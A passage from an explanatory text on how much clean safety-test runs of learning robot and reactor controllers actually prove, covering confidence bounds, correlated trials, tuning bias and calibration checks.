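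Some hazards are also irreversible. In the constant-offset system, the state can cross a limit and come back, so the share of time it spends outside is a sensible measure. For a robot that could get stuck in a ditch, the relevant measure is the probability of ever crossing the limit, which keeps rising during a long run unless the probability per step falls. The reactor simulation continued after violations and used the resulting data to improve the next batch. The researchers call this unrealistic, since a real plant might have shut down or been damaged before it could produce those data.

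### What a clean record proves

Suppose the miniature race car completed all 20 laps with its GP controller without touching the boundary. If each lap has the same failure probability $q$ and the laps are independent, the chance of 20 clean laps is $(1-q)^{20}$. This falls to 5 per cent at

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139 .$$

With 95 per cent confidence, 20 clean laps therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. For a larger number of clean laps $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. A designer needs 299 clean laps to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 20 laps raises the limit to 22 per cent.

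The same rule works for distance. The heavy Toronto robot drove 4.5 km without a violation, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that violations occur less often than about once every 1.5 km. To show with the same confidence that they occur less than once per million kilometres, the robot would have to drive 3 million kilometres without any.

These limits on the failure rate apply only if conditions stay the same, and a learning controller changes its own conditions. The Toronto robot's margins shrank as it gathered data, so it drove closer to its limits in later laps, and its clean early laps are weak evidence about the later ones. In the reactor study, the 20 clean first batches put an upper limit of 14 per cent on the first-batch failure rate. They provide no such limit for the tenth batch, when the controller used a different model and ran the reactor hotter.

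Repeated runs on one surface also count as only one test if the surface determines whether the controller is safe. A robot that drives 20 clean laps on each of five randomly chosen surfaces has completed a hundred clean laps, but the test has only five independent results, and up to 45 per cent of all surfaces could still be dangerous.

Tuning weakens the evidence further. A controller that fails in 10 per cent of laps has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 laps without failing. If engineers try ten equally poor settings, the chance that at least one passes is 73 per cent. They can avoid this by choosing a setting and then testing it on new laps.

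Checking the calibration provides more information per run than counting failures, because even the many harmless prediction errors are informative. Wang and Zhang check calibration while preparing the model, before the robot drives. But a check on one robot can miss persistent errors. In the constant-offset system, a robot with an offset of 0.3 has a typical error after 20 steps only 15 per cent larger than the standard method predicts, so the method looks nearly calibrated. For an offset of 1, the typical error is about three times the prediction. Roughly one robot in four has an offset between -0.3 and 0.3, and a designer who tests only one of these will miss the problem.

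Small tests are much better at comparing two controllers than at certifying one. On loose ground, the Toronto planner without a margin broke its limits in all ten trials, and the planner with a margin stayed within them in all ten. If the trials were independent and the margin made no difference, this result would occur by chance less than once in 180,000 experiments. The ten successful trials alone are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.
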